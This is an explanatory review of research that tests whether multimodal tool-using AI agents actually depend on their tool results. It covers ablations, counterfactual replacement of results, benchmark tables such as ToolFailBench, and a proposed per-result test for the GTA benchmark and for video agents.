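A model can get the same score with and without tools while solving different questions in each case. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked for this by comparing results on each question for Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents that call tools by writing code. They compared each agent with the same agent under a prompt that forbids code, and with a separate model that they trained on data from the same source with the tool calls removed. The 15 benchmarks they used cover real-world images, text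 in images, charts and mathematics.

At least one of these alternatives also solved 96.0% of the questions that Thyme solved with tools, and 93.2% of those that DeepEyesV2 solved.

The figure for Thyme is weak evidence about the effect of tools, because Thyme called them on only 804 of roughly 28,000 questions, so the comparison is mostly between two versions of the agent working without a tool. DeepEyesV2 called tools on nearly every question, which makes its figure more meaningful, but a good part of the overlap comes from the separately trained model. The published breakdown implies that DeepEyesV2 with its tools switched off solved about 85% of the questions it had solved with them.

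The share of DeepEyesV2's successes that neither alternative solved also varies widely between benchmarks. It was 25.7% on MathVision, 18.5% on TreeBench and 17.7% on LogicVista, but 0.7% on OCRBench. When it couldn't use tools, the agent failed almost half of the TreeBench problems it had solved earlier.

Some of these differences are probably chance, since a model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. The share of questions the agent got right only without tools gives an idea of how much. Of the questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it answered 9.3% correctly only with tools and 9.4% only without them. A second run with tools would provide a proper baseline by showing how many successes the agent fails to repeat under identical conditions.

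Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, apply similar accounting to a model's progress during training. At each stage, they divide the difference between accuracy with and without tools into four parts:

difference = failures fixed after a call + failures fixed without a call − successes lost after a call − successes lost without a call

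The two terms for cases without a tool call matter because describing a tool in the prompt can itself change a model's answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, most of the improvement from training with a cropping tool also appeared when the tool was off. Training mainly reduced how many correct answers were lost, and did little to increase how many wrong answers were fixed. A higher score after tool training is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to use the tool's results.

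### Keeping only the call or only the result

Guo and colleagues also edited finished runs in two ways. In one version, they kept the tool call, including its code, and replaced the result with an empty placeholder. In the other, they kept the result and deleted the call. The model then gave a final answer from the edited record.

| Agent and benchmark | Full run | Call only | Result only | Tools off |
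|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2, ChartQA | 88.1% | 87.1% | 80.2% | 83.3% |
| DeepEyesV2, TreeBench | 41.5% | 39.0% | 34.1% | 33.1% |
| DeepEyesV2, MathVerse | 52.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 48.6% |
| Thyme, ChartQA | 87.7% | 87.1% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| Thyme, TreeBench | 38.8% | 39.3% | 39.3% | 37.5% |
| Thyme, MathVerse | 47.3% | 46.7% | 47.4% | 41.6% |

DeepEyesV2 kept most of its accuracy with only the tool call and lost much more with only the result. Thyme's answers were slightly closer to those of its full run with only the result than with only the call. Guo and colleagues conclude that DeepEyesV2's behaviour depends more on the format of the call, and Thyme's more on the result the tool returns.

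A call can contain information as well as a format, though. If a model reads 12 and 30 off a chart and writes a program that adds them, the call contains everything needed to answer 42. DeepEyesV2 may do well with only its calls because they record what the model read from the image. Replacing each program with an irrelevant one of the same length would test this. If accuracy stayed high, the format alone would be enough to produce it.

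The result for Thyme is mostly noise. On the mathematics benchmarks, it called a tool on less than 1% of the questions, so the edits had almost nothing to change. Yet about 10% of its answers there switched between right and wrong in the result-only version. Random variation that large between runs would hide the small difference between Thyme's two versions.

Another possible edit changes the agent's written reasoning but not the tool's results. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* proposes this to test whether the reasoning affects how well the evidence supports the answer.

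### Results that contradict what a model remembers

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests text-only agents on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the tool returns an invented value, such as an unexpected share price, that differs from what the model probably remembers. An agent that reports this value must have taken it from the tool. The other 250 tasks need no tool. The benchmark distinguishes four failures: skipping the tool, ignoring its result, making up details, and calling a tool unnecessarily.

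| Model | Correct use of the tool | Tool skipped | Result ignored | Details invented | Unneeded calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

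Grok-4.3 had the best score of the 19 models. Apart from the two Llama models, every model ignored the tool's result in less than 6% of the tasks, and skipping the tool was by far the most common failure. DeepEyes does almost the opposite on V*, where it usually calls the tool and disregards the crop. But DeepEyes can see the whole image, while the agents in Soni's tests can get the invented value only from the tool.

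In each ToolFailBench task, the model makes a single tool call and then has to answer, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would check a surprising figure. Following a tool can also be a mistake. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) reports that agents' performance falls especially sharply when their tools return faulty outputs.

### Unnatural inputs, unneeded tools and small models

A random crop is an unusual input, since a working tool would return the region the model selected, and unusual inputs tend to disturb a model. This makes a large drop in score much harder to interpret than a steady score. DeepEyes's steady 83.8% is good evidence that its crops hardly matter, while Mini-o3's 23.6% combines several effects. The type of replacement also matters. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.4% with random crops, 28.8% with random noise and 61.8% with black images. In one printed example, it treated a black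 image as a technical fault and went back to the original picture. A model that does this can get the right answer without the crop even if it would normally have used it, so the crop was not *necessary* in the sense used earlier for video segments.

Switching the tools off also puts a model in a situation it wasn't trained for. A drop in score may come from the unfamiliar prompt, so the 5.5 points that Mini-o3 gains from tools could be an overestimate. This concern is weaker where the score doesn't drop.

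The strongest objection to the audits is that many of these questions don't need a tool. All six audited models scored between 80% and 84.2% on V* without one. If a model can see the answer in the full image, it's reasonable for it to disregard a crop, though the tool call is then unnecessary. The audits are therefore a fair description of what scores on these benchmarks show, but a poor guide to how the same models would behave on tasks they can't solve without tools.

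All the audited image models are also small and open, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some evidence on larger models comes from *Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026), in which an agent asks an image generator for a new view of a scene, for example with an obstacle removed. The agent was right in 87% of cases when the generated image was accurate, and in 43% when it wasn't. This comparison alone proves little, because easy scenes could produce both accurate images and right answers. But choosing the best of ten images, without changing the written reasoning, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 51.0% to 59.0%, so its answers evidently depended on the images it received.

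Anyone who runs the tools can replace every tool result, even with a commercial model, because this doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. VEG needs those probabilities, so testing a model that doesn't provide them would require repeated runs instead. Nobody appears to have published a full three-level audit of the flagship models of late 2026.

### Applying the test to GTA

GTA is well suited to replacing single results. Its tools are stateless, as *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) points out, so a call doesn't alter anything that later calls rely on. Its evaluation also stores tool responses and returns the same one whenever an agent makes the same call, according to *PAIR* (2026). A researcher could run the test like this:

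1. Run the agent normally and record every call and result.
2. Replace one result with a plausible value that leads to a different, definite answer.
3. Restart the run from that point, with everything before it unchanged, and let the agent continue.
4. Restart it from the same point with the original result, as a control.
5. Repeat both versions several times and compare how often the agent gives the answer that the replacement predicts.

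In the vitamin C task, the agent needs the vitamin C content of oranges (53 mg per 100 g) and the recommended intake (75 mg) to calculate the answer, 142 grams of orange.

| Edited result | New value | Answer if the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin C in oranges | 60 mg per 100 g | 75 / 60 × 100 = 125 grams |
| Recommended intake | 90 mg | 90 / 53 × 100 = 170 grams |
| Calculator output | 120 | 120 grams |

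If an agent's answer changes to 125 grams after the first edit but stays at 142 after the second, the agent used the search result for oranges but took the recommended intake from memory. If the answer also stays at 142 after the third edit, the agent may have checked the calculator's output, which is good practice and not a failure to use tools. The researcher should read the agent's explanation before counting an unchanged answer as an error.

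The test needs an extra condition when the model can see the image. In the fish oil task, an agent that can read the label itself should still answer 58 days when the text-recognition tool reports the wrong number of capsules. Running the task again with the image hidden from the model but available to the tools would show whether the agent can use the tool's result when it has no other source.

Nobody appears to have published this test for GTA. The closest is the experiment in which Gao and colleagues removed the images.

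### Video agents

AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on a video agent in *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*. The agent searches a long video for relevant frames, a VLM describes them in text, and a planner answers from the descriptions. The researchers scrambled the visual structure of the frames the agent had chosen, then repeated the description and answering steps. As a control, they also repeated those steps with the frames intact.

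On 1,258 questions from LVBench, a benchmark of long videos, the answer changed in 63.9% of the runs with scrambled frames and 34.6% of those with intact frames. Answers can change even with intact frames because the VLM describes the same frames differently each time, and the new wording can change the answer. The 29.3-point difference is the effect of the frames' content. Without the intact-frame runs as a control, this effect would have seemed more than twice as large.

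The average effect was stable, at about 29 points in each of three repetitions, but the result for a single question is much less reliable. If a question has change rates of d with scrambled frames and s with intact ones, and the researcher repeats each version k times, the standard error of the difference is:

√( [d(1 − d) + s(1 − s)] / k )

With the average rates and three repetitions, this is 0.39, which is larger than the effect itself. Ten repetitions reduce it to 0.21. A few repetitions per question are therefore enough to measure how much an agent relies on its tools overall, but identifying which individual answers depended on them would take many more.

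An answer can depend on the retrieved frames even when they are the wrong ones. The agent answered 568 questions correctly, but for 293 of them, none of the footage it retrieved overlapped the interval that annotators had marked. Some of that footage may have contained other valid evidence, and some answers were probably guesses.

Other work suggests ways to adapt the test. *StreamFlow* (2026) replaces a video model's stored memory with the memory from another example and keeps everything else the same, so the model still receives normal-looking input. *VideoSEAL* (2026) changes the agent's design. Its planner chooses the footage, and a separate model answers using only the question and that footage. The planner can therefore affect the answer only through the footage it chooses, although the second model could still guess from the question.

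For a causal question, the best replacement for the retrieved segment is a matching clip with a different cause, such as the one in which the dog walks past and a child pulls the cloth. An agent that uses the segment to identify the cause should say that the cup would have fallen without the dog. Testers can therefore predict the new answer, whereas scrambled frames can show only that the answer changes. No published study appears to have tried this replacement on a benchmark of causal questions.
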